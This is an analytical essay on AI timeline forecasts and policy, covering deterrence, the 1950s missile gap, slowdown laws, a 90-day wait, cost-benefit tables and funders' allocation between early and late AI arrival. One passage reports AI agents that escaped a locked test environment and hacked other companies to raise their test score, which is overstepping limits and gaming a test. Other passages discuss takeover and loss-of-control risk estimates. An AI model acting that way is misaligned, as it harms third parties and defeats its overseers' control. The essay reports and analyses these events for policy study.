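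Deterrence is attractive because it slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote Rendall's paper, acknowledge this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think deterrence would be most important if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, was close. They expect it to delay AI rather than stop it for good, and they worry mainly about military escalation. If developers made their projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile attacks, so the security that every AI company needs against theft would make the world less stable.

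Other critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their response *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They say either country might still risk war if it saw the other's AI improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

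A state would first have to detect a rival's bid for dominance. METR spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and could not tell whether the company was improving its models 1.3 times or three times as fast as before. A foreign intelligence service would know less. Suppose it detected 80% of real bids and raised a false alarm in 10% of years without one. If the chance of a real bid in a given year were 5%, only about 30% of its alarms would be real (0.04 out of 0.135), and a state that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project. If the chance were 35%, about 81% would be real. Deterrence therefore depends on the forecast more than chip controls do, since the forecast also determines whether an alarm is believable.

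The total risk of war from a standing threat of sabotage also grows the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. If the threat adds a 1% risk of war each year, the total is about 3% over three years and 11% over twelve. That risk may be worth taking if superintelligence arrives early and would have been decisive. If it arrives late, the states will have run the larger risk to prevent something that was not going to happen in those years. If it gives no lasting advantage, they will have risked war over something that mattered less than they feared.

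### Five problems and one trajectory

Mitre's testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, lists five problems that AGI poses for national security. Assessing a crash programme against each one shows what a government gives up when it plans for a single future. The assessments in the right-hand column follow from the arguments above and are not Mitre's.

| Problem | Effect of a crash programme |
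|---|---|
| A sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond | May win the weapon first |
| A gradual shift in power as states adopt AI in their armies and economies | Little help, if money and experts go to invention instead of adoption |
| Non-experts who learn to make dangerous weapons | Brings the ability sooner, unless secrecy holds |
| AI that acts beyond human control | Leaves less time for safety work |
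| Instability as states and companies race | Makes it worse |

Mitre warned that states' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether being first would matter, could be as important to stability as the technology itself. A government that publishes a strategy based on imminent, decisive AI therefore also tells its rivals what to fear. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre recommended planning for a range of contingencies, including a loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) likewise argues that nobody can know AI's exact course, so officials should be humble about their preferred strategy and ready to change it.

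In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. It would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also argues for letting states verify one another's weapons, on the grounds that AI's long-term abilities are easier to predict than next year's events.

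These measures give a rival much less reason to respond, and most would be useful in 2045 as well as in 2028. But they would be a poor substitute for a lead if AI arrived suddenly and gave its first owner control over everyone else. A government that chooses them is judging that such an outcome is unlikely, or that racing would not leave it much better off if it happened.

### The missile gap

The United States has had an argument of this kind before, and later evidence settled it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. For the next four years American politicians argued over a "missile gap", the prospect that the Soviet Union would soon have a large enough lead in missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. Declassified intelligence estimates show how the numbers changed.

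| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Estimate of August 1958 | Could have 10 in 1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first 10 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with no large increase expected soon |
| Later historical research | About 4 operational launchers in 1961 |

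The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build if it made the effort, but in public debate they were treated as predictions of what it would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because secret U-2 flights had found so few missiles, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights. The estimates fell sharply in 1961, mainly because American satellites had by then photographed most of the places where the missiles might be.

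By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes and agreed to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he saw no sign of one, yet the next month Kennedy asked Congress for more money for missiles. The programme no longer depended on the forecast that had helped to start it. By the late 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 missile submarines.

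McNamara admitted in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also said that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. As part of the settlement, the Americans secretly agreed to remove their own missiles from Turkey. The false forecast was only one cause of these events, since the Air Force and the missile makers had their own reasons to want more missiles.

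The comparison with AI is closest on China's intentions, where officials again have to judge whether a rival is doing everything it could. It is weaker in other ways. Nobody in 1958 doubted that long-range missiles would work, but people disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and how powerful it will be. An unnecessary race to superintelligence might also produce a system that nobody can control, whereas an unnecessary missile stays in its silo.

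Photographs settled the argument in 1961, and satellites can't do the same for AI. They can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. The United States would have had to wait about three years for better evidence in 1958, and waiting might never settle the question of a rival's AI.

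American intelligence has also underestimated Soviet weapons programs. In 1948 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the mid-1960s, a few years after overestimating Soviet missiles, American analysts repeatedly underestimated how many the Soviet Union would build.

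## Slowing AI development and imposing costly safety rules

Some people who expect rapid AI progress want their country to build powerful AI before a rival does, while others want everyone to build it later. In March 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, explained in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, why he hesitated to recommend drastic measures. He thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he was uneasy about policies that made sense only if he was right.

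Until then he had recommended what he called "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They included independent testing groups, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, stronger security at AI companies, and more chip factories and power stations. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. But people would probably regret stronger measures if progress turned out to be slow. Very strict security would slow AI companies' research and make them unpleasant to work in, and the companies might eventually abandon it. A law requiring outside tests before each release would cause delays and perhaps a backlash like the one against a Californian safety bill the year before. Dramatic warnings about a particular misuse might persuade politicians, but if the misuse didn't happen, people would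 take the next warning less seriously.

Some entries on the no-regret list are doubtful. Companies can lose a lot of money by building too many data centres, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would regret anything that speeds it up. Critics in the AI safety community complained that Clark was also worrying about the wrong regrets. They pointed out that Dario Amodei, his chief executive, had spoken of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, and argued that annoying engineers was a minor worry by comparison. Other readers replied that Clark was urging people to take the stronger measures more seriously, which is the more natural reading. Still, he described in detail only the harm strict rules would do if progress is slow, not the harm that could result from not having them if progress is rapid.

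An action first justified by a forecast can later be justified by what AI systems already do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Mandatory testing is now easier to justify without a forecast, because the systems that need it already exist. Since the agents escaped during a test, the rules would also have to cover how companies run their tests.

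### From preparing to slow down to slowing down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Amodei and Clark (Willison 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted governments to have these tools but were not yet asking for a slowdown.

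Very little confidence in a forecast is enough to justify that request. In the earlier example, a government could spend 5 preparing an action that costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100. If it then learns in time whether progress is rapid, preparing is better than either doing nothing or acting at once, as long as the probability of rapid progress is between about 7% and 83%.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown how badly such systems could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators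 the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China.

He also argued that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing either. Today's models can do both, and he thinks another year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown can come too early as well as too late, and its value depends on what researchers can do with the time.

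In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model (one of the most advanced), submit it to outside testing and admit permanent evaluators. A regulator could block the training or release of a dangerous model. For 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that safety work would be exempt from the wait and that the law would apply only to the leading companies.

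The case for requiring assessments, tests and evaluators depends little on a forecast. A three-month wait before a company uses its newest model in research is more useful if progress is rapid, but the company also loses more by waiting. If AI contributes little to research, the company loses little, so legislators don't have to predict when the rule will begin to matter. Using the power to block training requires the most judgment. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds but suggested no values, and Anthropic's own thresholds were hard to apply once its models came near them.

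### Calls for a pause

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues argued that if the Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, the industry should pause and governments should then negotiate an international agreement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Under this proposal, if negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

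Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. That makes an international agreement necessary, but it doesn't by itself require an immediate pause. The urgency comes almost entirely from the forecast of rapid progress, because if automated research were ten years away, researchers would get many of the years they need without a pause.

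Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives another reason to pause now. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years, meaning that AI systems would control what happens in the world and no government could stop them. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%.

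He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise China could steal a very powerful system while it was still improving, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw it misbehaving. This argument also depends on rapid progress, because companies with ten years could strengthen their security without stopping research.

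Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model supports his figures. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His one-year estimate then more than doubled in about two months. Mother Jones reports that most people who fear an AI takeover still think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months away.

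Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The case for a ban hardly depends on when superintelligence could be built, because the ban would impose little burden beyond enforcement until then. Its merits depend on whether superintelligence could ever be safe and whether other countries would join.

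### What a slowdown gives up

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every month of delay means more people will die of diseases that AI could have cured.

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how large a risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth of 10% a year. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, they should accept a 33% risk. If each doubling is worth less than the last, the figure falls to 2% or lower, because people who are already rich would rather live longer than buy more. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these people should accept a risk of about 25%. People who agree on how dangerous AI is and how soon it will advance can therefore still disagree about slowing it, because they expect different benefits or value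 them differently.

Rules can also discourage work that they don't forbid. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they obey the new rules. That would give them a reason to be more careful than the rules require, but it would also leave them less certain what they can do without being held liable.

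Other critics suspect that the leading companies would benefit from their own restrictions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out, and that nobody would control the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Exempting smaller companies partly answers this complaint, but a start-up would still face rules shaped by its rivals once it reached the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that companies could satisfy requirements for risk reports and testing without becoming safer. Both problems could occur if the rules mainly produced paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily.

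Rivals could also catch up. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In Lifland's model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Two months is a sixth to a third of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and five months is most of a six-month lead. American companies may lose some of their lead even without a slowdown, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods for training the most advanced systems. If a slower pace let companies protect those methods, it would shrink the lead by less than these fractions suggest.

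Governments have been reluctant to slow AI development. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help with later agreements but does not limit research.

### If 2027 passes quietly

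Clark's worry about false alarms now applies to the people who have warned about 2027. Suppose a loud warning raises the chance that governments act in time by 20 percentage points if the danger arrives next year. If it doesn't arrive, people trust the next warning less, and the chance that governments act on it falls by 10 points. If the danger is certain to come eventually, the first warning raises the overall chance that governments act in time only if the danger has more than a one in three chance of coming next year (10/(20 + 10)).

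That is roughly Christiano's estimate of the probability of superintelligence within a year, so on these figures even someone who agrees with him would gain nothing on average by sounding the alarm. If the loss from a quiet year were only 5 points, the threshold would fall to 20%. Both numbers are guesses, because nobody has measured how much a false alarm about AI reduces trust.

The wording of a warning probably affects how much trust is lost if the predicted event doesn't happen. An uneventful 2027 would not contradict someone who gave a one in three chance, but it would embarrass someone who announced that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". That phrase comes from the title of the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which is more careful than its title, but many people will see only the title. Christiano told his audience that much of the risk lies beyond the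 next year. He also sees no evidence that AI progress will slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), so he could still make his case in 2028.

Even if governments prevented a disaster by restraining AI in 2027, critics could say that none had been coming. Forecasters could reduce this problem by publishing beforehand what they expect to see along the way, such as the share of research that AI will lead by a given month. People could then check the forecast against what happened before any restriction took effect.

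### What economists' models add

Jones's study estimates how much to spend on reducing AI risk, though it covers spending on safety, not delay. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Valuing a life at $10 million, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, investing 5% of GDP annually could be worthwhile, provided the spending works.

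The date affects this calculation less than how well the spending works. Ignoring interest, the same 1% risk spread over forty years would justify spending 2.5% of GDP a year. Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario* that the best share falls to 5.9% of GDP if spending can cut the risk by only a fifth, compared with the 15.8% Jones found when it can cut the risk by half. The best share rises to 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, although his model allows for exceptions.

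In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be harmful, and that an industry may be unable to abandon after adopting it. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as years without harm make a disaster look less likely. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that a tax on the technology combined with restrictions in particular industries might work best.

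Their most surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Suppose that using AI in an industry this year gains 10 but has a 5% chance of causing permanent damage of 300. The average damage is 15, so adopting it now loses 5. If experience elsewhere lowers the chance of damage to 2% by next year, the average damage falls to 6 and adoption gains 4. If AI were twice as productive and twice as damaging, adopting now would lose 10 and waiting would gain 8, so the benefit of waiting would double from 9 to 18.

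The model does not account for a rival country that might adopt the technology first. A delay before AI companies use a new AI system for research resembles the restrictions on particular industries. It applies to the use of AI where mistakes may be hardest to undo, because each system helps train the next.

### A 90-day wait

Suppose an American law imposes a 90-day wait and all its costs and benefits fall on Americans. If progress is slow, the law prevents no harm and costs $50 billion in delayed products and paperwork. If progress is rapid, it delays the automation of office work by five months, the longest delay in Lifland's range. If that automation would add 10% to annual output of $31 trillion, the delay costs about $1.3 trillion.

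Suppose the wait lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9.9% if progress is rapid. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion. Subtracting the $1.3 trillion cost leaves a net gain of $2.1 trillion. The break-even probability of rapid progress is 50/(50 + 2,100), or about 2%.

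The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Assumption | Net gain if progress is rapid | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $2.1 trillion | 2% |
| The law costs twice as much if progress is slow | $2.1 trillion | 5% |
| The delayed output is worth twice as much | $0.8 trillion | 6% |
| The wait lowers the risk by half as much | $0.4 trillion | 11% |
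| The wait lowers the risk by a third as much | −$0.2 trillion | None |
| AI would also halve the death rate | −$4.2 trillion | None |
| AI would also halve the death rate, and the wait lowers the risk by 0.5 points | $9.5 trillion | Below 1% |

The death rate matters so much because about 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, a five-month delay would cause about 625,000 additional deaths, a loss of $6.25 trillion at $10 million per life. This probably overstates the loss, since most people who die are old and a cure would give them fewer extra years than the average American has left.

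The most important assumption is how much the wait lowers the risk. Nobody has measured this, and a small change in it can decide whether the law is worthwhile. Leaving the death rate aside, whether the chance of rapid progress is 20% or 65% matters only if the wait lowers the risk by between about 0.039 and 0.044 percentage points. Above that range the law is worthwhile at both probabilities, and below it the law is a mistake at both.

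Amodei's and Lifland's views of safety research imply quite different reductions in risk. If two extra years would halve a 10% risk, in line with Amodei's optimism, and each month helps equally, a five-month delay would lower the risk by about one percentage point. That is far more than needed to justify the law, even if AI would halve the death rate. If halving the risk took ten years, which is closer to Lifland's view, five months would lower it by about 0.2 points, just short of the 0.22 needed to outweigh the lives lost to delay. Lifland still supports the delay, as a first step towards a much longer slowdown.

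Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run gives a little evidence of what companies do with extra time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The work is useful, but the number of fixes doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

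If the wait let a less careful developer take the lead and that added 0.1 points of risk, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit in the example. An agreement that imposed the same wait on Chinese companies would remove much of this danger.

A wait must also cover enough of a company's work to cause a real delay. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses it as hopelessly short, assuming that dangerous AI might be six generations of Claude away and that six waits would therefore total only 84 days. Lifland estimates an even shorter delay, about two weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher and four for the automation of office work, probably because a company can continue its research with the previous model. For the longer wait, he assumes it began in January 2027 and covered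 every small improvement, which he calls generous. If a law had only a 50% chance of taking effect before the milestone, its net gain would halve and its break-even probability would rise from 2% to 5%. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in mid-2027, probably only voluntary limits or emergency powers could help in time.

The case for a full pause depends much more on the forecast. Suppose a pause delays everything by a year and lowers the risk at the same rate per month as the wait. If progress is rapid, the pause lowers the risk by 0.24 points, which is worth about $8.2 trillion, and costs $3.1 trillion in delayed output, for a net gain of $5.1 trillion. If progress is slow, it stops a year of ordinary improvements and leaves companies paying for data centres they can't fully use. If those losses total $1 trillion, the pause breaks even when the probability of rapid progress is about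 16%. If they total $2 trillion, it breaks even at 28%.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo's estimate would justify the pause at either cost, while Erdil's would justify it only at the lower one. Either estimate would justify the 90-day wait as first described. Both men think the United States should stop antagonising China if the world may need a treaty on superintelligence.

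## Dividing people and money between early and late arrival

A charitable funder can divide its money between projects that will matter if powerful AI arrives in 2028 and projects that will matter if it arrives in 2040. Research groups can divide their staff in the same way, and a person choosing a career faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. A government considering a 90-day wait, by contrast, either imposes it or doesn't.

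To divide money between early and late arrival, a funder needs to estimate both the probability of each period and its *leverage*, meaning how much a unit of effort achieves there. Giving 15% of the money to a 15% chance of early arrival ignores the possibility that an hour of work may achieve much more in one future than in another. If it achieves three times as much when AI arrives early, a 15% chance of early arrival deserves the same weight as a 45% chance of an ordinary future.

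### How 15% becomes 44%

*Timelines to what?*, a worked example published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in June 2026, starts from the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may fall before or after any technical milestone. It largely adopts the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, who gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028. Yet Greenblatt put only 15% of the total importance of these decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

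The author then assumes that effort counts three times as much before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. Applying these multipliers gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which total 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives the first row of the table, and the other rows use different multipliers.

| Multipliers (before 2029, 2029–2036, after 2036) | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
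|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| Equal | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Reversed (1/3, 1, 3) | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

Nearly two thirds of the 44% comes from the multipliers. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and admits they may be "totally wrong". Greenblatt gives the reasons for a high early multiplier. Few people are preparing for early arrival, whereas governments will probably take the problem more seriously if they have more time. Work is also easier to aim at the near future, because the companies, political leaders and training methods involved are probably the ones people already know.

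A better forecast would also change the result. Greenblatt gave these shares before METR's assessment of Anthropic moved several forecasts earlier. If the share before 2029 rose to 25%, at the expense of the years after 2036, applying the original multipliers would raise it to 58%. But changing a multiplier by a given proportion has the same effect as changing a probability by that proportion. Forecasters have spent years on the probabilities, while the multipliers have had little attention, as Delaney also complains in *What timelines to act on*.

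The best share to spend on early arrival also depends on how quickly returns fall, so it may not be 44%. If each extra dollar aimed at a period did as much good as the last, a funder should put everything into the period with the largest weight. Spending 44% on early arrival is best if each doubling of the money aimed at a period adds the same amount of good. If returns fall more slowly, so that it takes four times the money to do twice the good, the best share is about 63%. The multiplier of 3 should also shrink as more people work on early arrival, since part of it reflects how few do now.

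### Ord's case for slow projects

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the lasting disagreement among experts is a reason for a broad forecast. Someone confident of a narrow range of years has to believe that equally well-informed people are almost certainly wrong. Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early arrival. He worries that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival, not just hedging against it.

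Much of the most valuable work takes years to produce results. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant when Allan Dafoe described the field to him ten years ago. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close.

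His estimate that a new book would keep 80% of its value, given a one in five chance that AI arrives first, compares the book's value with and without that risk. To choose between the book and something quicker, a person also has to estimate how much good the quicker work would do. Suppose the quick project does 1 unit of good if AI arrives late and either 1 or 3 units if it arrives early, while the slow project does no good if AI arrives early. The table shows how much good the slow project must do in the late case to match the quick one on average. The probabilities of early arrival are the two ends of the range given above for the next five years and a point between them.

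| Chance that AI arrives first | Early effort counts the same | Early effort counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 units | 1.75 units |
| 40% | 1.7 units | 3 units |
| 65% | 2.9 units | 6.6 units |

Ord accepts that the leverage of early work sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. But a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should keep to it about half the time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. That is true in every row of the table, but few projects are ten times better, and the people proposing them are poor judges of which ones are.

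### Whether early work carries over

The table treats quick work as fully useful even if AI arrives late. A commenter on Ord's essay thought this was roughly right. The commenter agreed that forecasts should be broad but still wanted most people to focus on early arrival, partly because work aimed at early arrival transfers fairly well to late arrival, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to early arrival. For example, techniques for controlling today's AI systems might also help control later ones, but a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late if AI arrives in 2028.

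How much it matters whether the quick work carries over depends on the forecast. At a 20% chance of early arrival, with early effort counting triple, the slow project has to do 1.75 units of good if the quick work carries over completely. If none of it carries over, 0.75 units is enough, so the slow project is the better choice even when it is the less impressive of the two. At a 65% chance, going from complete carryover to none only lowers the requirement from 6.6 units to 5.6.

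Work aimed at early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Another reader replied that AI companies already use the prospect of early arrival to justify building more powerful systems themselves. Ord worries about campaigners who give up their principles to please whoever is in power now, since by 2035 other people may be in charge. These objections apply to particular ways of preparing, and not to better monitoring of AI systems, for example. But they show that a funder should ask what each "urgent" project would leave behind in 2035.

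Delaney adds that it is easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round, because there is time to change course if AI comes late. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence. For example, a movement that grows by recruiting people who recruit others can't make up for a late start by spending more at the end.

Ord had already sorted work in this way in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People are more likely to work on the wrong part of a danger when it is further off, a problem he called *nearsightedness*. He thought it plausible that research on a specific distant risk was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while an hour spent on building a movement or finding a better strategy could be worth ten times as much if done early. So he recommended that people build general resources first and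 leave most of the specialised research until later. One reader objected that a movement needs real research to attract people.

At the time, a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, 26 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away, so the same reasoning favours direct work more than it did then. It can also guide how a funder spends money set aside for late arrival. Detailed research on the AI of 2040 would probably focus on the wrong systems, but training people, founding institutions and building relations with officials in several countries would be useful whatever AI looks like by then.

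### Where effort counts most

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, challenges the high multiplier for early arrival. Its main point is that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the resulting future is. If a small group then seizes all power, the work has achieved less than it seemed to.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance that the future goes very well, given no takeover, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 and if it does so by the end of 2035. They multiplied the chances of clearing four hurdles.

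| Hurdle | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 16% | 20% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 35% | 42% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

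The two differ about fivefold on how likely a very good future is, but both think a future saved in 2035 is worth more than one saved in 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%. For someone who could cut the risk of takeover in 2035 by one percentage point, focusing on 2027 is therefore better only if they could cut the risk then by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Both value a future saved in 2045 less than one saved in 2035, mainly because they think China would be more likely to lead by then and that extreme concentration of power would be more likely if it did.

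These ratios are smaller than the disputed multipliers. If Coefficient Giving's multiplier of 3 measures only how much risk an hour of work removes, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 gives about 2.3 or 2. After a similar adjustment for the years after 2036, the share for the period before 2029 falls from 44% to between 35% and 40%. So the argument weakens the case for early work but doesn't overturn it. Forethought also calls the note rough, and its two authors say they might have rated the 2027 future the most valuable on another day.

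Their advice for different kinds of contributor is probably better supported. Researchers and officials who already know the subject can start work at once, and they will be in short supply if AI arrives in 2027. Large sums of money are harder to use quickly, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year on organisations that don't exist yet. With more time, a funder can build up those organisations, and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of controllable AI systems to do research. Taylor and MacAskill therefore think funders trying to prevent a takeover should plan for AI arriving nearer to 2035. They tentatively suggest 2045 for work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, because that work only helps if there is no takeover, which is more likely if people have longer to prepare.

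How dangerous someone thinks AI is can also favor preparing for either early or late arrival. Delaney points out that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, so work should focus there. If the risk is very high, early arrival may be close to hopeless, and effort may matter most for later arrival, when people still have a chance. Weighing these and other reasons, Delaney tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of a forecast, which is early 2029 in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast and around 2033 in Ord's. Delaney calls this very simplistic, and using a single date leaves out the late futures that Ord wants somebody to prepare for.

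### One person and a whole community

Coefficient Giving's example of a personal decision is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. If every period has the same multiplier, a person who skips the degree contributes during periods worth 15, 25 and 20, for a total of 60. A person who takes it misses the first period and contributes 1.4 × 45, or 63, so the degree is slightly better. With a multiplier of 3 before 2029, skipping the degree is worth 90 and taking it is still worth 63. The two choices are equal at a multiplier of only 1.2, so the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured. The author, who is on a four-year leave from a master's degree, will probably not go back.

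Under the same weights, building a career first can be the better choice for someone with more to gain. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in May 2026 that a person who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. If a graduate achieves nothing until 2037 and is then ten times as effective, that path is worth 133 (10 × 13.3) on the weights that put 44% before 2029, against 103 for working at a graduate's level throughout. Building a career first is better if it makes the graduate more than about eight times as effective. Established experts have much less to gain from further training, so Todd thinks they can concentrate on early arrival.

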